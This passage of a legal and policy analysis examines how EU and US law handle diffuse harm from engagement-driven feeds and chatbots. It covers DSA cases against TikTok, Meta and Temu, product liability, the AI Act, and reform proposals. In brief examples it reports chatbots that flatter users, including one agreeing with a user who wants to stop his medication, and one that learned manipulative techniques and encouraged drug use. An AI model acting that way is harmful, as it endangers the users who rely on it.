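| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year |
| 40 | Give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks |

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach. Negligence is enough for a fine, and the Commission does not have to identify anyone the service injured. A platform that made 20,000 of a million teenagers ill, as in the earlier example, would have to record the risk and reduce it even if none of them could win a lawsuit.

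The European Commission fined Temu for failing to assess its risks properly. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. A very high percentage of the chargers that testers bought there failed basic safety tests. Temu had also not properly assessed how its recommender system could spread illegal products. According to Jahangir's *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026), the fine was the largest yet under the DSA, ahead of X's €120 million fine for transparency failures. Laboratories can test a charger in an afternoon but have no comparable test for a video feed.

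### TikTok Lite

The first case that the Commission closed under the DSA took 105 days and concerned TikTok Lite, an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Adults earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange them for vouchers. Article 34 requires a risk assessment before the launch of such a feature, and TikTok had not done one.

The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August the Commission made TikTok's promise to permanently withdraw the programme from the EU legally binding.

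The Commission could act within days, before anyone fell ill, because TikTok had skipped a required step. The case was also easy because TikTok gave up only a new programme in two countries, not the main feed on which its whole business depends.

### The case against TikTok's main feed

The Commission opened a wider investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024, IT-Online reported. Almost two years later, on 6 February 2026, it published findings on addictive design. These are preliminary, so TikTok can reply before the Commission decides.

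In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission accuses TikTok of not adequately assessing how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could harm its users. It says TikTok "disregarded important indicators of compulsive use", such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also says TikTok's safeguards do not work well, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental controls take time and skill to set up. The Commission suggests disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and changing the recommender system.

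TikTok called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge it by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). ByteDance, then TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine could be about $11 billion.

Two more sets of preliminary findings followed. In July the Commission objected that strangers could see minors' accounts (McNeil (2026), in *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*). The November findings concerned "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to a user's interest in sad videos or weight loss by recommending more and more similar videos. Officials said this was the first time an EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, according to Martin (2026),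 in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate". By early December 2026 the Commission had not made a final decision on any of the three sets of findings.

The November findings concern the proxy metric itself, viewing time. The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on it and to give more weight to what users say they want (Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The judge in New Mexico had refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, partly because of American free speech law and Section 230, neither of which binds the Commission. Stated preferences are also a proxy, though probably a better one. Ranking tweets by them did little to reduce attacks on opponents in Milli and colleagues' study, and a depressed teenager may ask for sad videos.

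The Commission writes only that features like these "may lead to compulsive behaviour", and the deactivation experiments found small average effects, so the size of the harm is uncertain. That uncertainty is a poor excuse for not assessing the risk under Article 34, because a company that does not know how large a risk is has more reason to study it. It is a better argument against major changes under Article 35, which requires proportionate measures, because rebuilding the feed is easier to justify if the harm is large or falls heavily on a few people.

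### What TikTok's own assessment measured

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. In it, TikTok accepts that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even if every video follows the rules. TikTok rated its "Online Engagement Risks" as medium-high before safeguards and medium afterwards. These ratings cover rabbit holes, overuse, dangerous challenges and other risks together, so a reader cannot tell how serious TikTok thinks any one of them is.

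The main safeguard is software that avoids showing similar videos in a row. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it allows. As evidence for the medium rating, it cites removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, but the safeguard deals with videos that break no rules. TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show a lonely girl 40 permitted videos about loneliness in an evening, which the removal figures would not reflect.

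TikTok could measure the right thing fairly easily. It could switch the safeguard off for a random group of adult users for a few days, and count how often each group gets, say, five videos on the same sad theme within an hour. Instead, Isola finds, it judges its tools for users by how many people adopt them. (The auditor of Meta's US settlement will face the same temptation to count features instead of effects.)

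According to their critics, Temu's and TikTok's assessments have much the same fault. Each describes a general risk in reasonable terms but offers little evidence about what the company's own users encounter. Two assessments are too few to judge the whole system, and one of the critics is the Commission, which is prosecuting both companies. Even weak reports are of some use, though. Isola could point to the gap only because TikTok had to publish its reasoning, whereas an American plaintiff would have had to sue to see that reasoning.

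The DSA has two other checks on such reports. One is the annual audit, though the platform chooses and pays the auditor. The other is outside research. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for data that platforms do not publish. This access could eventually make it possible to do the long-term studies that are missing for feeds, but only if companies cooperate. In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok was not giving researchers proper access even to public data.

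### Meta and the size of the threat

The Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook on 10 July 2026, after investigating for just over two years. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) describes time limits that teenagers can dismiss, including those on by default. The Commission also accuses Meta of disregarding information about how long minors use the apps at night. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

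Hajdari (2026), in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, estimates that the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion. That is far larger than the fines so far, and about what Meta has guaranteed to pay the US states over ten years.

Even the maximum fine may not deter a company if the case takes long enough. Suppose a feature adds 3% to a company's annual revenue, and the Commission takes three years to reach a decision. By then the company has gained 9% of a year's revenue, while the maximum fine is 6%. Over three years, the fine exceeds the gain only if the feature adds less than 2% a year. The order to change the feature therefore matters more than the fine, and the Commission can add periodic penalties if the company ignores the order.

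The Commission's power to order these particular changes is open to dispute. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings "contestable" and describes the findings as largely strategic and symbolic. Article 35 lists changes to a service's design and recommender system only as examples of what a company might do, and it does not ban autoplay or infinite scroll. Meta could argue that it may choose its own remedy, and the Commission would then have to show that the remedy does not work. Dittmer's *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (2026) draws on Amnesty International's research on TikTok and argues for binding design rules, which would save the Commission from repeating this argument with each company.

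### Software under the Product Liability Directive

None of these fines goes to users. The DSA lets users seek compensation for losses that a breach caused, but they must prove their case under national law. They can also claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. They do not have to prove carelessness under the directive, but they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

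Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. That includes AI systems, as well as free apps if a company supplies them commercially. In the United States, whether software is a product is still disputed in the court cases against OpenAI. An app that was available before the deadline can come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially.

Information, however, is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A column in the paper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have been minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes the content of digital files. European courts will therefore face the same problem as American courts in separating design from content. A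 TikTok video is information and the program that recommends it is software, but a chatbot's harmful advice could be either.

Compensation covers death, physical injury, damaged property, lost data and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The preamble refers courts to the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which includes depression and gaming disorder but has no entry for social media addiction. A claimant like Kaley in Los Angeles would do better to rely on her depression and anxiety than on addiction to social media.

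The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Someone who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose what it knows, with some protection for trade secrets. This is a bigger change than it would be in the United States, because in many European countries the parties to a lawsuit have had little right to see each other's documents. Courts must also presume certain facts unless the company disproves them.

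| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| Defect | The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered |
| Defect | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use |
| Causation | The product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect |
| Defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that the missing fact is likely |

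### Why diffuse harm still mostly falls outside

The last presumption seems designed for algorithms that nobody outside the company understands, but the claimant must still show that causation is likely. The teenager whose illness has a 17% chance of being due to the product cannot do that, and neither can other claimants whose evidence is statistical and weak. The presumption helps claimants with fairly good evidence, especially where courts normally demand near-certainty, as in Germany, because "likely" is a lower standard.

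The presumption about typical damage might help claimants more, since depression could be typical of a feed that keeps children awake, but a company could try to rebut it with the same 17% figure.

Circumstantial evidence can sometimes help a claimant prove causation. In 2017 the Court of Justice considered the case of a Frenchman who had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination. It held that a court may infer causation from facts such as the timing and the lack of a family history, even if medical research has not established a link. Such facts are rarely available when a teenager becomes depressed after five years of using several apps.

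The directive also excludes most people affected by diffuse harm. A month of worse sleep or a lost friendship is not a medically recognised injury. Only individuals can claim, so a school district could not recover its spending on counsellors, and a government could not add up a population's illnesses as New Mexico did. Consumer organisations can bring claims on behalf of many people, which makes small claims cheaper to pursue, but pooling a thousand claims that each have a 17% chance does not make any of them likely.

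### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed a second law for victims of AI, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including some that product liability does not cover, such as those over discrimination by hiring software. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume one link in the causal chain.

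Suppose a company carelessly trains a chatbot to agree with everyone. The chatbot then agrees with a user who wants to stop taking his medication, and he becomes ill. To win damages, he has to prove that the careless training led to the reply and that the reply led to his illness. Under the proposal, the court could have presumed the first link once he had proved the carelessness and shown that it probably influenced the reply. He would still have had to prove the second link, where most claims over diffuse harm fail. The proposal would therefore have helped people who could not find out how an AI system worked, but hardly anyone who struggled to prove causation because their illness had many possible causes.

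In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Industry critics had argued that the Product Liability Directive and the AI Act made it unnecessary. That is roughly true for physical injuries and diagnosed illnesses, but less so for discrimination, where victims of an opaque system have to rely on national fault rules.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

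The AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. It applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

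Because the effect is enough, a company cannot defend itself by showing that it only wanted good ratings. The word "purposefully" suggests that intent is required, but the Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned such techniques in this way.

Significant harm is the harder condition to meet. Encouraging drug use, as that chatbot did, would surely meet it. A regulator would struggle to show that the reluctance to apologise that Cheng and colleagues measured significantly harms any one user. The ban might still apply, since it mentions harm to groups as well as individuals. The Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as their age or disability, and its preamble says that harm under that ban can accumulate over time. No regulator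 has yet tested whether many small harms can add up to a significant one.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which is aimed more directly at engagement and would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. According to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, this proposal and the KIDS Act, proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

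Under the Digital Fairness Act, companies would have to let users switch off features designed to encourage compulsive use, as well as features that companies could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it (Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*). The foreseeability test would cover features that unintentionally became compulsive through A/B testing. Any breach of the new digital rules would count as unfair in itself, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of turnover in large cross-border cases, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

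A less noticed clause of the proposal may matter as much, because it treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", like buying something (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Consumer law forbids unfair practices that lead people into such decisions. A regulator could then treat an unwanted extra hour of scrolling as the harm, without needing a diagnosis. It would still have to show that the practice was unfair, because a service can also keep people watching by fair means, such as showing a good film.

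*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission expects the proposals to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time. Spread over about 450 million people, that is roughly €30 each, too little to sue over. The estimate also covers subscription traps and other practices unrelated to feeds.

Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves too much to users. The Commission's own cases support her objection, because it faulted TikTok and Meta for tools that depend on users' and parents' effort, and told Meta to turn autoplay off by default. Its proposal instead gives adults a switch that they must find themselves. However, users can turn off autoplay without losing friends, so those who want to do it aren't caught in the trap that keeps students on TikTok.

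The Commission proposes stricter rules for children in the KIDS Act, which would set a minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account. Children aged 13 and 14 could have only a "mini account" through a parent, limited to an hour a day (Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). The Act would also switch off AI chatbots for minors, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*.

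Neither proposal is law. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on both and can change them. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it entered into force, so adults are unlikely to get their switch before 2028.

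## Proposals for harm with no identifiable victim

In the earlier example of one million teenagers, a product caused 20,000 of 120,000 illnesses and its maker owed no one damages. Some reformers want courts to award damages for such harm in a new way. Others would rely on design duties, penalties, taxes or compulsory research. Most of these ideas have not been tested on feeds and chatbots, but several have precedents in the law on drugs, vaccines and pollution.

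### Damages in proportion to probability

Under market-share liability, each manufacturer pays damages in proportion to its share of the market (Embryo Project Encyclopedia). The rule comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers alleged that the DES their mothers took had given them cancer, but neither could find out which company had made it. The Supreme Court of California ruled four to three that they could still sue.

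That rule alone would not help the teenagers. Sindell knew that a company had harmed her but not which one, whereas a sick teenager does not know whether any company did. In *Targeting Children*, the legal scholar Michal Lavi therefore proposes making companies pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm, even when that probability is below 50%. She borrows the idea from "loss of chance" cases, in which courts compensate, for example, a patient whose doctor missed a tumour for the lost chance of a cure.

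Suppose each illness costs $60,000 and three companies supply the product. The probability of causation is one in six, so each of the 120,000 people receives $10,000.

| Company | Share of hours used | Pays each ill teenager | Pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $5,000 | $600 million |
| B | 30% | $3,000 | $360 million |
| C | 20% | $2,000 | $240 million |
| All three | 100% | $10,000 | $1.2 billion |

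The total equals the full cost of the 20,000 extra cases.

The obvious objection is that most of the money goes to people the product did not harm. The 100,000 who would have fallen ill anyway get $10,000 each, while the 20,000 whom the product harmed get only a sixth of what they are owed. The reply is that no court can tell the two groups apart, and that the companies at least pay the right total.

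Companies face the cost of the harm they cause only if the data are good. A court would need to know the number of ill users, the cost of an illness, each company's share and the relative risk. If the true relative risk were 1.1 instead of 1.2, there would be 10,000 extra cases rather than 20,000, and the bill should be half as large.

The shares are also a problem because some feeds are more harmful than others, whereas DES was the same compound whoever made it. Suppose company C makes its feed harmless, which prevents 4,000 illnesses and $240 million in damages. The total bill falls to $960 million, and C still owes 20% of it, or $192 million. C saves only $48 million, and its rivals save the rest. A court could instead weight the shares by how harmful each feed is, but it would need a separate relative risk for each product, and most teenagers use several.

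One of Lavi's examples suggests how proportional damages might work. In the month after Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a girl's suicide, suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 rose by 28.9%. If the series caused the whole increase, there was about a 22% chance that it caused any one of those deaths. The chance would be higher for children who had watched it. A father whose daughter died soon after watching sued Netflix for recommending the series to children, and a federal court dismissed the case. Proportional damages would have let him claim part of his loss, but the 28.9% rise followed the release of the series, and nobody has measured how much the recommendations added.

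Courts have used market-share liability mainly for DES. California's Supreme Court later limited it by holding that a 10% market share was too small for a manufacturer to be sued alone. The nearest equivalent for social media is the New Mexico nuisance judgment, in which the judge reduced Meta's payment partly because of its market share.

### Duties of care and loyalty

Lavi's main proposal is to ban companies from targeting algorithmic recommendations at anyone under 18, and to treat doing so as a breach of their duty of care. Adults would have to opt in to recommendations, and people who did not verify their age would get none. Children could still search for whatever they liked.

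The ban covers all recommendations, so a company would not have to work out which ones are harmful. Lavi hopes this will help the ban survive a First Amendment challenge. But she would give damages only to children who received harmful recommendations, acted on them, and suffered severe injury or death. Courts would then still have to decide which recommendations were harmful, and a child whose only injury was poor sleep would receive no damages.

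The ban would remove good recommendations along with bad ones. Lavi replies that recommendations can narrow what children see, because children flooded with suggestions stop looking for things themselves. That is plausible, but on Facebook in 2020 the feed without an algorithm contained more untrustworthy news than the algorithmic feed.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed treating companies that hold a lot of personal data as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users a duty of loyalty. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or a lawyer, must act in the interests of the person who relies on them. Under this duty, a company could not use its knowledge that a user sleeps badly to keep her scrolling at 2 am.

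The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit from engagement. Balkin's answer is that the law already limits how companies may make money, and a duty to users could take priority. That seems legally right, but judges would still have to decide what loyalty requires when a user keeps clicking on posts that make her angry. Companies would owe this duty only to users, so it would not cover harm that spills over to their friends.

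Legislators have tried imposing milder duties on platforms. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires them to keep children away from harmful content and to check or estimate users' ages. California passed a design code for children's services in 2022, but a federal judge held in 2023 that it probably violated the First Amendment.

### Penalties for what an algorithm promotes

A penalty removes the need to work out what an injury cost. California's legislature passed a bill imposing penalties, Senate Bill 771, in September 2025, by 51 votes to 2 in the Assembly and 30 to 8 in the Senate. It applied to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue that violated, or helped others violate, certain state civil rights laws on threats, violence and harassment.

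The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 771* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives maximum fines of $1 million for a knowing violation and $500,000 for a reckless one, though news reports described these as set amounts. A court could double the fines if the victim was a child. The bill also deemed a platform to know how its own algorithms work, which would have made it harder to plead ignorance.

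Opponents said the bill would make platforms delete lawful posts. FIRE, a free-speech group, called the liability "broad" and "vague" in its *Veto Request* (2025). Trade groups also warned of penalties in the billions for each violation, but the highest possible penalty was $2 million. Senator Henry Stern, who wrote the bill, replied that a platform whose algorithm helps to spread criminal content should meet the same standard as a citizen who does so, according to Straight Arrow News' *CA bill would fine social media sites that allow algorithmic spread*. His reply answers objections to the principle of liability better than it answers the concern about lawful posts, because a platform that cannot check every post may still delete anything that looks risky.

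Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. In his message, printed in the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2025), he called the bill "premature" and said the state should first find out whether existing civil rights laws were enough. The veto became final on 2 March 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB771*.

The bill would have done little about diffuse harm, because each case would still have needed a plaintiff and a violation of civil rights law. The New Mexico jury's penalties against Meta are a better model, because they required no proof of illness.

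### Taxing advertising or attention

The economist Paul Romer proposed in 2019 that governments tax revenue from targeted advertising, at higher rates for larger companies. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, also economists, later suggested a 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. They argue that the pursuit of engagement for advertising revenue was "critical" to the spread of hateful and radicalising posts. The law professor Aziz Huq repeats this claim in *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity*.

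Such a tax needs no victim and no proof of causation, but it affects ranking less than one might expect. Suppose a new set of ranking weights would bring in $100 million of advertising revenue and cost nothing to introduce. At a tax rate of 50%, the company would still keep $50 million, so it would introduce them. The tax works mainly by making subscriptions more attractive than advertising, since a company paid by subscription has less reason to keep people on its service for longer.

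A tax on time would affect that third hour directly. If an app earns five cents from a user's third hour in a day and owes ten cents in tax on it, the company is better off if she stops after two. But legislators would have to set the rate. If each of the million teenagers in the example used the product for 500 hours, a tax equal to the $1.2 billion of harm would be $2.40 an hour. That calculation relies on the same disputed relative risk as proportional damages.

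Under either tax, poorer users might have to pay for services they now get free. Exempting small companies would protect new competitors but would create a legal problem in the United States. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few large newspapers. Defenders of the tax would have to persuade judges that taxing a few large platforms is different.

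In 2021, Maryland passed the first US state tax on digital advertising to raise money for schools, and companies challenged it in court. Its rates, from 2.5% to 10%, are too low to remove most of the financial reward for engagement.

### Responsibility for the objective, and compensation funds

Hilbert offers a reason to hold companies responsible for outputs they did not predict. A person has to choose every machine-learning system's objective before it can learn. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose maker chooses the odds but not the result of each roll.

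A die lands on six five times in a row about once in 7,800 attempts. If each such run injured someone, and 900 million people each made one attempt, the die's maker could expect about 116,000 injuries without knowing who would be hurt. Hilbert would grade a company's blame by how specifically it intended a result and how far it could have foreseen that result. He adds that companies can change the odds. On one child-safety benchmark, OpenAI's score for avoiding emotional manipulation rose from 8% with GPT-4o to 90% with GPT-5.2, then fell to 77% with GPT-5.4.

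This is a good answer to the excuse that nobody intended the harm, but it does less for a plaintiff who cannot show that the company's choice made her ill. Hilbert (who has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI) points to existing schemes that pay despite uncertainty. A tax on every dose finances the US vaccine injury fund, and about 60% of its awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators pool their insurance, and companies that share responsibility for a polluted site can each be made to pay part of the clean-up.

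### Compulsory experiments

Proportional damages and a tax on time both depend on an estimate of how much harm a feed causes, and nobody has one for a modern feed. A regulator could require the largest companies to produce it by running experiments with a control group for a year or more and publishing the results, whatever they are. Karan Lala's *TikTok the Tortfeasor* proposes a US agency that can demand companies' data and coordinate independent research. Compulsory experiments would extend those powers.

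Such an experiment should assign whole schools to each group, so that it includes effects among friends. Detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations takes 4,400 people per group when individuals are assigned separately. Assigning whole schools takes more, because pupils at the same school resemble one another and each adds less information. With 500 pupils per school and 1% of the variation lying between schools, each group needs about six times as many people, or 54 schools. Companies that already test changes on millions of people could easily run an experiment of this size.

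Companies already experiment on children whenever they run an A/B test that includes teenagers, which weakens the objection that such experiments are wrong. A more serious objection is that a company that expects to be sued over the results has an incentive to run a weak experiment. Independent researchers would therefore have to design it, and the company would have to disclose any other changes it made to the feed during the experiment. The dispute over Meta's emergency measures in 2020 showed why this disclosure is needed.

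Compulsory publication could also counter the danger Masnick saw in the Los Angeles verdict, that companies will stop looking for harm. Lala shares that worry and notes that Meta restricted its staff's access to research after leaks. If every large company had to run the same experiment, none could gain an advantage by not looking for harm.

The precedents so far, the 2020 election experiments and Project Mercury, were voluntary, and Meta never published the second.

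### Lawsuits or rules set in advance

Lala prefers rules to lawsuits because courts see only the finished product, whereas the harm starts with the metrics that staff use to approve changes. Suppose a new colour for the "Follow" button makes people follow more accounts, and people who follow more accounts post more harmful material. A company that measures only follows will keep the new colour. The agency Lala proposes could require the company to measure harmful posts too, and could set how much weight they get.

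A company that loses a lawsuit over a missing warning can simply add one. Lala cites a study in which 98% of people signing up to an invented social network accepted terms that included handing over their first-born child. The study also weakens Hilbert's suggestion that a clear warning can shift responsibility to the user. Lala adds that people with mild injuries are unlikely to sue.

But an agency can choose a bad proxy too. Lala imagines a rule that sexual content must make up less than 0.1% of what minors see, and says Instagram could comply by showing them more high-quality posts. If a girl sees two sexual posts among 1,000, the rate is 0.2%. If Instagram then shows her another 1,100 harmless posts, the rate falls below 0.1%, although she has still seen two sexual posts and has spent about twice as long on the app.

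Huq doubts both liability and regulation. He argues that liability for ranking has no natural limit, because demoting one kind of post always promotes another. If a platform removes posts that endorse political violence, it has more room for posts that make teenagers unhappy. This is a strong objection to suing over what a feed recommends, but not to suing over autoplay, which a company can turn off without promoting anything. He also points out that EU regulation relies on companies to document their own faults, as critics of TikTok's risk assessment have also found.

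Huq would rather build platforms that are sheltered from the need to maximise profit. His models are Wikipedia and the BBC. The BBC's editors give continuous feedback on its recommendation software. Another European public broadcaster's software identifies users with narrow, one-sided viewing habits and offers them more variety. Huq admits that neither Wikipedia nor the BBC is really a social network or operates on the scale of Instagram.

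### The case for restraint

The best evidence suggests that average effects are small, and they could be even smaller for some products. If the companies in the example had to pay $1.2 billion and the true relative risk turned out to be 1.0, they would have paid for harm that did not exist. If governments wait and the true relative risk is 1.2, teenagers bear harm valued at the same amount. Because either choice could be wrong, there is a case for starting with experiments, which cost little and are easy to stop.

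Users' choices also matter. Lala notes that billions of people use social media every day without becoming compulsive users, and that anyone can turn off notifications. Even in the collective trap experiment, about half of the students on Instagram saw no benefit in the app disappearing, and a measure that drove it out of business would take away something many of them value.

Liability can also suppress a product that does more good than harm. Suppose a chatbot makes 20,000 people ill and keeps 30,000 others well. Its maker could face claims from the first group but would get no credit for the second. The maker might therefore withdraw the chatbot or make it refuse to discuss anything personal.

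In 1986, lawsuits were driving vaccine manufacturers out of the market, so Congress sent most injury claims to a tax-funded compensation scheme. This kept vaccines on sale and still paid people who were injured. The scheme uses an official table that lists injuries and how soon after a dose each one must appear. Researchers cannot yet write such a table for social media feeds, because depression can follow years of use and has many other causes.
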